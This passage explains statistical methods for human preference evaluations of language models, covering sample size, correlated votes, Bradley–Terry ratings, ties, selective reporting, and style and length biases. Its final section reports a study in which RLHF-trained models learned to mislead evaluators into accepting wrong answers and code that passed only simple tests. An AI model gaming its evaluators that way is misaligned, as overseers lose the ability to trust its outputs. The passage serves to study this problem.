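Weng and colleagues describe their human evaluation as not statistically powered, meaning it was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. With 92 decisive votes (votes that pick a winner), it would usually detect only a preference of about 65% or higher. The observed preference was 84%, so 150 pairs are enough to show which version this judge preferred. It is harder to know whether three unpaid volunteers recruited internally have the same tastes as other people, and the interval from 65% to 76% doesn't cover that uncertainty.

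### How many comparisons to collect

Before voting starts, the evaluator should choose the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose there are no ties and the true win rate is close to 50%. The standard error is then about 0.5/√n for n independent pairs. To pass a two-sided 5% test, the observed win rate must be 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To have an 80% chance of passing, the true win rate must be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. If d is the distance from 50%, then

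d = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n = 1.96/d².

This 80% chance is called the test's power. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives the corresponding formula for 90% power as n = 2.63/d².

| True win rate | Pairs for 80% power | Pairs for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 70% | 50 | 65 |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many decisive votes. Ties raise the number of comparisons needed, because they don't count toward this total. If judges call ties on 40% of pairs, an evaluator needs about 1,300 comparisons to get 780 decisive votes.

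Small differences are common between strong systems. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* looked at 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. Six pairs had win rates within 10 points of 50%, typically about 7 points away. Detecting a difference of that size with 90% power takes around 500 votes. A study with 100 votes would probably miss it, so a claim that quality has not fallen needs a non-inferiority test.

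The same paper recommends a pilot study of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the improvement. In its example, a win rate of 56% in 50 pilot votes implies a full study of 731 votes. But with only 50 votes, the interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%. The full study needs 6,600 votes if the true win rate is 52%, and about 120 if it is 65%. A pilot is therefore a poor way to set the size of the study, though it is a good way to find confusing instructions and estimate how often judges call ties.

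### Repeated votes on the same prompts

All these calculations assume that the votes are independent. Ten people who judge the same pair of answers see the same strengths and mistakes, so their votes tend to agree, and the tenth vote adds less information than the first.

The within-prompt correlation, written ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if votes on the same prompt are no more alike than votes on different prompts, and 1 if they are always identical. Suppose each vote has variance v and each prompt gets k votes. The variance of their sum includes k terms of size v, one for each vote, and k(k − 1) terms of size ρv, one for each ordered pair of different votes. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

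(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Independent votes would have a variance of v/k, so the second bracket is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance, called the design effect. With ten votes per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. With 100 prompts, the 1,000 votes carry as much information as 1,000 / 3.7 = 270 independent ones. For a win rate near 50%, this makes the margin of error 6 points instead of 3. Even unlimited votes on those 100 prompts could never carry more information than 100 / 0.3 = 333 independent votes.

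*The Granularity Gap* (2026) analysed 8,830 model responses to the same 350 prompts as though they were independent. The within-prompt correlation was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15 and the effective sample size was about 1,716. By the paper's own account, its confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide.

The bootstrap accounts for repeated votes on the same prompt if it draws whole prompts, with all their votes. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does this. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals by four models, so each set of four proposals produced six pairs. Drawing whole sets instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11 to 27%, though the most common ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 samples. In arena data the correction can be negligible, because visitors rarely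 type the same prompt.

#### When judges have different tastes

Votes by the same judge can also be related. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that seven students each read 20 pairs of short stories by GPT-5 and GPT-4o and preferred GPT-5's story in 60% of the 140 votes. Treating the votes as independent gives an interval from 52% to 68%, which suggests a real preference. The researchers also resampled the 20 pairs, and GPT-5 came out ahead in 99.9% of the samples.

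But the students had very different tastes. Across all the study's comparisons, one student chose the newer reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 37%. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which the odds of a vote for GPT-5 depended on an overall preference, the pair of stories and the student judging them. Allowing for variation between story pairs and between students widened the interval to 43% to 78%. Because that range extends below 50%, another seven students might well prefer GPT-4o.

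Both analyses can be right because they estimate different things. Resampling the pairs shows that these seven students would probably prefer GPT-5 on similar stories. A prediction about readers in general has to account for differences between judges, and recruiting more judges would improve it more than adding stories.

### Comparing several systems with the Bradley–Terry model

A developer with one new version and one original needs only the win rate. With five versions, each pair of versions has its own win rate, and the Bradley–Terry model summarises all ten with one strength per version. If versions A and B have strengths a and b,

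chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If versions A and B have strengths a and b, the odds that A wins are e^(a − b). Equal strengths give a 50% win rate, and a gap of 0.41 gives odds of 1.5, or a 60% win rate. The analyst estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the actual votes most probable. Only the gaps between strengths affect the odds, so the analyst fixes one version's strength at any convenient number. A's results against C and D also help to estimate its strength relative to B, which is useful when some pairs have few votes.

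Elo ratings use the same curve in different units: one unit of Bradley–Terry strength is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. If ties are left out, the first judge's 77 wins and 15 losses give the trained model a lead of ln(77/15) = 1.64, or 284 Elo points. Counting each tie as half a win cuts the lead to 153 points, so an Elo gap is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

The traditional Elo method updates the ratings after every vote:

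new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. With K at 10, a system expected to win 60% of the time gains 4 points for a win and loses 6 for a loss. The final ratings depend on the order of the votes, which makes sense for chess players who improve over time but not for a model that never changes. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once avoids this dependence on order. Chatbot Arena began with Elo but now uses Bradley–Terry.

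#### Where one strength per system fails

The standard Bradley–Terry calculation assumes that votes are independent, that the comparisons are a fair sample, and that each system has a single strength, which rules out circular preferences. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the single-strength assumption on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. For example, strengths estimated from results against other models predicted that Llama 3 70B would have a 60.3% win rate against the smaller Llama 3 8B. The larger model won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them.

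The researchers multiplied the gap between two models' strengths by a factor estimated for different kinds of pairs, with unrelated models set to 1. The factor was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, which raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57% and one of 70% to 76%. This is probably because near-copies share most of their habits, so judges decide on the few details that differ, while unrelated models differ in many ways and judges' varied tastes bring the win rate closer to 50%.

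Leaderboard ratings may therefore understate how often a new version would beat the old one, which is another reason to compare the two directly. The size of the effect depends partly on how ties are counted. Judges called ties in 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. Counting ties as half a win, instead of dropping them, reduced the multiplier from 1.37 to 1.19.

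#### What a tie tells a rating system

The original Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the simple solution, which is to count a tie as half a win for each side, and two older models that treat it as a third outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge calls a tie when the difference seems smaller than some threshold. The Davidson model makes the chances of a win, a tie and a loss proportional to

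e^(d/2), ν and e^(−d/2),

where d is the gap in strength and ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how readily judges call ties. For the first judge's votes, d is 1.64 and ν is 1.71. The model then predicts that this judge would call a tie on 46% of pairs from two equally strong systems.

Both models assume that ties become more common as systems get closer in strength, but Tang and colleagues found almost no such link in individual arena votes. They therefore tested whether rating systems should ignore ties. They went through three collections of votes in chronological order, using the current ratings to predict each result before updating them. Skipping the updates after ties made the predictions more accurate in 11 of 12 tests, even though the systems still had to predict ties. The average gain was between 0.5% and 3%, depending on the rating system. Skipping the same number of votes at random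 made almost no difference.

In Elo, for instance, a tie pulls the two ratings together, which is a mistake if the answers tied only because the prompt was easy. But the gain was small, and predicting arena votes is a different task from measuring the effect of a change. Dropping ties from a win rate hides how often the change made no noticeable difference.

#### Rankings that depend on a few votes

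Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader of a ranking. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. The changes they found are therefore real, though the method could miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

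| Collection | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two Chatbot Arena votes moved a version of GPT-4 from second place to first. Both votes were surprise losses, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprise losses count heavily because a vote's effect on a model's estimated strength depends on how far the result was from the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, one loss lowers its estimated strength as much as 19 wins raise it.

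The finding means that when two models rank close together, their order is weak evidence about which is better. It doesn't mean that the ratings as a whole are unstable, because the two leading models were both versions of GPT-4 with almost equal strengths, and the researchers deliberately removed the votes that would change the ranking most. An evaluator can do the same check on a single pair of systems by counting how many wins would have to be removed to reverse the result. Reversing the first judge's preference in Weng and colleagues' study would take the removal of 63 of the 77 wins, while a result of 505 to 495 would reverse if 11 wins were removed.

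### Selective reporting

An evaluator can calculate everything correctly and still mislead readers by choosing which results to report. Suppose a change makes no difference, and the evaluator tests it separately on 20 kinds of prompt. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the evaluator reported only the kind of prompt that seemed to improve, readers would mistake a chance result for a real effect.

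The Holm correction limits this risk. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed) must be below 0.05/20 to count as significant, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below 5%. *evalci* applies either correction to every comparison in the analysis, including those the user might prefer to leave out. In the study of short stories, 18 results each had their own interval, and five of these intervals excluded 50%. About one would do so by chance if there were no real differences, and the researchers said they hadn't adjusted for this.

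Choosing the best of several versions creates the same problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some large companies tested several versions privately on Chatbot Arena and could publish only the best result. If a developer makes ten versions that are exactly as good as the original and collects 1,000 decisive votes on each, the highest of the ten win rates will average about 52.4%. Collecting new votes on the chosen version with new prompts gives a fair estimate.

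Stopping early can be just as misleading. If an evaluator checks the result after every 100 votes and stops as soon as it passes a 5% test, the chance of a false alarm by the 1,000th vote is about 19%. Stopping early also makes a real improvement look too large. At the first check, a result needs a win rate of about 60% to pass, so if the true rate is 52%, any study that stops there with a win for the new version will exaggerate the improvement. To keep the total risk of a false alarm near 5%, the evaluator can fix the number of votes in advance and test only once, or plan the ten checks and use a threshold of about 1% at each.

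The rule for counting ties is the easiest thing to change after the votes are in, because changing it doesn't require collecting or removing any data. From the votes of the third human judge in Weng and colleagues' study, a critic of the training could report a win rate of 45% by counting ties as losses, and a supporter could report 92% by counting them as wins. In a closer contest, counting ties as wins can hide a loss. If the new answers had 40 wins, 15 ties and 45 losses, their win rate would be 55% under that rule, even though judges preferred the originals more often. Weng and colleagues published the wins, ties and losses for every judge, so readers can apply whichever rule fits their question.

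## Length, formatting and style in judges' choices

Judges tend to choose the longer of two answers, and the one with more bold text, headings and lists. Length and layout may sway judges regardless of what an answer says, for example because a long answer looks like more work. Or good answers may tend to be longer because they are more complete, and tidier because they are better organised. If a change makes a system's answers longer and they win 60% of comparisons, the gain may therefore be real, or little except the answers' appearance may have improved.

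### Longer answers usually win

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same Nvidia language model into a chatbot. People at a conference and online then compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which was which. When the answers differed in length and the voter picked a winner, the longer one won 72% of 999 votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long.

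Each pair came from two different chatbots, and the three with the lowest ratings often wrote short answers, so these figures don't show that people would have liked any one chatbot better if it had written more. One of the three wrote answers under 150 characters, about two lines of text, 21% of the time. An answer that short will often leave out something the person wanted, so some of the 72% probably reflects a preference for complete answers.

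### Bold text, length and vocabulary on a French arena

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes, leaving out ties, from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Visitors continued the conversation after voting in 11% of cases. To measure only what voters could see when they voted, the researchers cut each conversation off at the vote and removed any hidden reasoning.

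For each pair, they calculated how far the two answers differed in features such as the amount of bold text. They then estimated how much an answer's odds of winning rose when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer, a typical size for the difference. They also estimated a Bradley–Terry strength for each of the 116 models, because otherwise a strong model that uses a lot of bold text would make bold text look more persuasive than it is.

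The table shows the change in the odds of winning associated with each formatting feature when the researchers considered it alone, with the other formatting features, and with everything else they measured. The last column converts the third estimate into a win rate, assuming the two answers would otherwise be equally likely to win.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With everything | Win rate |
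|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% | 50.4% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% | 53.9% |

The 19% for bold text in the second column would raise the odds in an even contest from 1 to 1.19, a win rate of about 54%. Each effect is small, but an answer is often ahead on several features at once. If it is one standard deviation ahead on bold text, headings and length, its odds are 1.11 × 1.068 × 1.083 = 1.28, a win rate of 56%.

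The estimates shrink from left to right because the features usually occur together. Long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, so when researchers test one feature alone, its estimate includes the effects of the others. No column gives the effect of adding bold text to an otherwise unchanged answer.

Vocabulary variety is the average share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch. It is almost unrelated to length, which may be why its estimate is steadier. It may partly reflect how specific an answer is, since technical terms and names increase it. When the researchers left out capitalised words, a rough way to remove names, the estimate fell from 16.8% to 13.3%.

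Length mattered most among short answers. When the data were split at the median length, a one-standard-deviation lead in length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among the shorter answers but by only 6.3% among the longer ones. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the longer one would win 59% and 52% of the time, respectively. This pattern is consistent with judges wanting a complete answer and caring less about extra words once they have one.

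#### Longer conversations and different tasks

About 11% of the votes came after the visitor had sent at least two messages, and bold text had a much weaker link with winning in these conversations. When the analysis included only formatting, a lead in bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning after one message and 7.4% higher odds after several, which correspond to win rates of 56.5% and 51.8%. When it also accounted for length and language, the increases in odds were 15.8% and 3.1%. The link with vocabulary variety hardly changed, at 16.2% and 13.7%.

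Perhaps layout matters less to people once they have seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But visitors chose whether to continue the conversation, and those who did may have had different requests or read more carefully from the start. Zilinskas and colleagues treat the difference as a pattern to test because they can't tell from their data whether longer conversations cause it.

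The results also varied by task. Code blocks raised an answer's odds of being chosen by 13.1% for coding requests but lowered them by 6.1% for writing requests. Bold text raised the odds by 38.9% for advice but had no clear effect for translations. These differences suggest that judges partly reward a layout that suits the request, since a general liking for formatting should raise the odds for every task. The evidence is rough, because the researchers sorted the prompts by keywords and about a third fitted none of the categories.

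### What people say they want and what they rate highly

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people say they value in AI answers with how they rate them. It covers 29,347 answers from PRISM, a public dataset from 2023. PRISM's 1,396 participants first used sliders to say how important it was that an AI's answers be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. They then held several conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

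Of the 12 features the researchers measured, length had the strongest link with the ratings, although the survey never asked about it. The table compares answers to the same prompt and shows how many points the rating rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features, after adjusting for the other features and for which model wrote the answer.

| Feature | Change in rating |
|---|---|
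| Length | +5.6 points |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.7 points |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 points |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.1 points |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.1 points |

The median answer was only 57 words long, so many participants may have had good reason to want longer ones. The same link, though weaker, appeared later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model, so it doesn't come only from differences between models.

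People's stated priorities were a poor guide to which measured features they rewarded. The researchers used a rough measure for each of seven attributes, such as the density of numbers and names for how informative an answer was. On average across the seven, people who called an attribute important gave its measure little or no extra weight. But they did give relatively high ratings to models that other participants had described as strong on that attribute. So stated priorities partly reflected what people valued, and part of the mismatch probably comes from the crude measures.

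Length may influence ratings because participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. Longer answers often do contain more information, so this impression may be right, but the ratings can't confirm it because nobody checked the answers' facts.

Specific comments were more useful than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. An evaluator who wants to know whether judges find the new answers too long should therefore ask that directly, rather than ask whether they value concise writing.

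#### Measuring the content as well

Another approach is to test whether length still matters after accounting for content. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo grade pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena on properties such as amount of information, clarity and severity of errors. The researchers counted the words separately, then estimated how much each property affected people's votes when the others were equal.

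For requests for advice, rich information had the strongest effect, followed by length and good formatting. For casual conversation and questions about values, length had the strongest effect. This suggests that judges sometimes prefer longer answers for reasons other than the information they add. However, GPT-4-Turbo graded information on a scale with only four levels, so two answers with the same grade could contain different amounts of information, and the longer one would usually contain more.

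### How style control works

Arenas try to remove the effect of length and formatting with style control. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − g₁z₁ − g₂z₂ − …)).

As before, a and b are the two systems' strengths. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings. Each g, estimated from the votes, measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. If the answers match on every feature, all the z terms are zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The gap between a and b therefore estimates how the systems would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

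For length, the calculation starts with

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative, so extra words matter more when the answers are short. Adding 20 words to a 20-word answer gives 20 / 60 = 0.33, while adding them to a 500-word answer gives 20 / 1,020 = 0.02. The analyst then rescales the result so that one unit of z is one standard deviation. If g for length is 0.249, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has e^0.249 = 1.28 times the odds of winning, which raises its win rate from 50% to 56% if the two answers are otherwise evenly matched.

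That value of g comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced style control on Chatbot Arena. At the time, the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, level with the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes two reasons found by reading the votes. GPT-4o-mini used a lot of lists and line breaks, and Claude refused too many requests. Adjusting for length, headings, bold text and lists moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. Length accounted for most of the adjustment, since g was no higher than 0.031 for any other feature.

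Style control can only adjust for features that someone has measured. Arena, as the site is now called, later tested a version that also covers emoji and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers won 64% of comparisons with neutral ones and 78% with negative ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. In those cases, controlling for tone would penalise the model for following instructions.

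The values of g also differ between groups of voters and systems. RSI Arena used the same formula in two rounds of voting, and the agents trained their chatbots further between the rounds.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
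| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The RSI Arena estimates come from 795 and 1,096 votes and have wide error margins. Even so, the differences are large enough that an evaluator shouldn't apply a value of g from one arena to another set of judges.

### Why an adjusted result may be less accurate

Style control can change a ranking a lot. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. After they also adjusted for length and language, 36 of the 116 models were at least ten places from their original rank. On the public Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, which used more recent votes, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

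The researchers compared the rankings with tests that don't depend on arena votes, to check whether the adjusted order is more accurate and not just more believable to many people. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Test | Models in common | Original ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
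| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests with enough models to compare. The differences were small and could be due to chance, so we can't conclude that adjustment makes a ranking worse, but there is no sign that it makes one better. The check is also limited because the Epoch index had no matching scores for GPT-5.3 or that version of Mistral Medium, the two models that moved so far on the public leaderboard. And a model can be good at advanced mathematics without giving the answers that most people find useful.

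#### How adjustment can remove a real improvement

Suppose a system often leaves out the last step of the instructions it gives, and a change makes it include that step. The new answers win 60% of comparisons, or odds of 1.5, and are one standard deviation longer than the originals. With the 2024 value of g for length, style control divides the odds by 1.28, leaving odds of 1.17, or a win rate of 54%. The adjustment removes more than half of the lead, even though the added text was the improvement. The same adjustment would have been sensible if the change had added filler instead. The formula treats both cases the same way because it uses only the number of words.

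A rating adjusted for style can differ considerably from what people choose. In RSI Arena's second round, style control put Nvidia's own chatbot (1,054 points) almost level with the best one trained by an agent (1,061 points). But in an extra set of 65 direct comparisons between the two, voters chose Nvidia's 39 times and the other 18 times. Some of these comparisons let both chatbots search the web, and the ratings exclude those. Users receive answers at their actual length, so the direct result is a better guide to which chatbot they would prefer.

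The same experiment shows that judges' choices depend on more than length. Between the rounds, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. One chatbot's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its adjusted rating went from 207 points behind Nvidia's to 35 behind. Another chatbot's rating rose 98 points relative to Nvidia's while its answers stayed about the same length. The leading chatbot's median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305, and its rating stayed level with Nvidia's.

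The first of those gains is hard to interpret. The adjusted rating already allows for length, so the chatbot's answers may have improved in other ways. But the formula uses one value of g for all answers, and on Compar:IA length mattered far more among short answers than among long ones. Style control may therefore have corrected too little for voters' dislike of the original very short answers.

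When an evaluator tests a single change and every new answer is about 30% longer than the original, the relative length difference is nearly the same in every pair, and no calculation can separate the effect of length from the effects of everything else that changed. Separating them requires some new answers that are no longer than the originals. The evaluator can then look at the win rate among pairs of similar length, though those pairs may involve simpler prompts than the rest. The evaluator should report the unadjusted win rate alongside any adjusted one, so that readers can see how much the adjustment changes the result.

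### Experiments that change only the presentation

Changing the presentation while keeping the content fixed separates the two explanations. For formatting, a program can remove the bold, heading and list markers from an answer without changing its words. Judges then make two kinds of comparison.

| Comparison | If formatting itself wins votes | If formatting only accompanies better content |
|---|---|---|
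| The same words with and without formatting | The formatted version wins more than half | The votes split evenly |
| New and original answers, both in plain text | The new answers' lead shrinks | The new answers keep their lead |

LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in September 2026. They predict that formatting will matter more after one message than after several if its purpose is to help readers who have little else to base a judgement on.

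Length is harder to isolate, because adding words usually adds content. Yang and colleagues came close with the legal documents that they regenerated to reverse which one in each pair was longer. Twelve lawyers had preferred the better document in 70.3% of the original pairs. When the weaker document became the longer one, that fell to 43.7%. If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, then

50% + quality + length = 70.3% and 50% + quality − length = 43.7%.

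Solving these gives 7.0 points for quality and 13.3 for length, so the better documents would win 57% of comparisons at equal length. But the longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

In the original pairs, the size of the length gap hardly affected lawyers' choices. They chose the better document, which was almost always the longer one, 64% of the time when the gap was smallest and 66% when it was largest. In RSI Arena, a larger gap helped the longer answer much more, perhaps because some short answers there were too brief to be useful.

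Other researchers rewrote texts and asked people whether the quality had changed. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), six graduate students compared 250 answers with versions to which a model had added a few explanatory or linking phrases. They found no significant loss of quality. For *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), two people checked 320 research ideas rewritten in different styles and judged the quality equivalent in 90.9% of cases. Careful readers may therefore be hard to sway with style alone, although these were checks that the rewriting had worked, and people looking for changes in substance probably read differently from people choosing an answer they like.

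Studies of scientific writing are closer to an ordinary preference test, although they change the wording as well as the layout. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had readers compare scientific texts with AI paraphrases. Readers tended to find the paraphrases clearer and more exciting, but preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people chose between research summaries written by people, edited by AI or generated by AI. When they knew the source, 55% chose the edited version, but their preferences did not differ significantly when the source was hidden, so the editing itself may have had little effect.

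Presentation can also affect how readily judges pick a winner. In an experiment in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), some people read pairs of answers and others listened to them. Judges also scored each answer on a 100-point scale. When they picked a winner, the two scores were 41.7 points apart on average for readers and 27.9 for listeners. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of formatting, because listeners can't see bold text or headings but also can't skim or look back.

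Judges may have good reason to prefer the same words with headings, because headings and emphasis can help people learn. Zilinskas and colleagues cite Schneider and colleagues' 2018 analysis of 103 studies, which found that such cues helped people remember material and apply it to new problems. To test whether formatting helps in a particular case, an evaluator can give one group the formatted answers and another the plain ones, then ask both to find a fact or follow the instructions. If judges prefer the formatted version but people do no better with it, its appeal is mostly visual.

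An evaluator can add a small version of this experiment to an ordinary test of a change. Half the judges, chosen at random, see both answers with their formatting, and the other half see both as plain text. If the new answers win 60% of comparisons in the first group and 53% in the second, about seven points of their win rate depend on formatting. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power takes about 800 independent votes in each group, excluding ties. The evaluator should analyse answers that contain tables or code separately, because they can be unreadable without formatting.

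## Confident wording and factual errors that judges miss

Judges can tell from one reading whether an answer is fluent, well organised and confidently worded, but finding out whether it is true takes a search, a calculation or prior knowledge, and they rarely have long. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, people earned £0.30 for rating the overall quality of two answers and £0.60 for checking two answers for errors. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than a minute and a half to rate and less than three minutes to check. The researchers told the checkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The checkers agreed most about whether an answer had refused the request (0.94 on a scale corrected for chance) and least about whether it contained a factual error (0.64).

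Making a system sound more confident could therefore win votes without making it more accurate. It could also make errors harder to notice.

### How assertive wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues tested this in 2023 with five models, which summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. To vary the tone, they used four hidden instructions: answer "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", use simple language, or use complex language. They also collected a fifth set of answers with no extra instruction. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were.

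The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made. To estimate the true rates, the researchers themselves marked errors in 300 answers, about 60 for each instruction. The table leaves out refusals. An inconsistency is a misstatement of something in the prompt, such as a changed figure in a summary of an article.

| Instruction | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers | Inconsistencies found by crowdworkers | Inconsistencies found by researchers |
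|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three versions in the opposite order from the researchers. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would conclude that the assertive instruction had halved the rate of factual errors. By the researchers' count, the rate had not fallen. It may have risen, but 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to only about 6 and 14 answers, too few to be sure. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6%, however, is far too large to be chance.

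Complex vocabulary did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%.

Individual crowdworkers may have noticed more errors than the table shows. The researchers seem to have kept the most common of four people's labels for each answer, so an error that only one person spotted would not count.

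#### Assertiveness and overall quality

Answers that people rated as more assertive or more complex also received higher quality ratings, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.53. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises ratings, since a good answer may sound more assertive because it has something definite to say. Part of the correlation with assertiveness may also come from refusals, which people dislike and which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers under the cautious instruction. The comparison between instructions is better evidence. Average quality was slightly higher under the assertive instruction than with no instruction, and lowest under the cautious one.

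#### The distractor test

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested whether people can judge facts separately from everything else. Some pairs contained a distractor, an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. People rated the distractor below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it more often for factual errors and for contradicting itself. Neither problem depends on the prompt, and people had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Some of the "factual errors" they marked therefore probably reflected a general dislike of the answer, as the halo effect would predict.

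These experiments used models from 2023, so the error rates are out of date. The researchers who served as experts knew what they were testing, and they say their labels were not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the instruction changed the content as well as the tone. People rated each answer instead of choosing one, so the paper doesn't measure how many votes assertive wording wins.

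### Preference training and more convincing mistakes

If people reward answers that seem right, training a model on their judgements could teach it to seem right more often. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people became worse at spotting a model's wrong answers after the model was trained this way.

The first task used QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. A model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. The 35 evaluators on the reading task were native English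 speakers with relevant experience, and the ten on the programming task were students who knew Python. All of them earned more for correct decisions.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had no large collection of human judgements. They had noticed that people mostly ran a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

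| Training | Rise in answers people approved | Wrong decisions by evaluators, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

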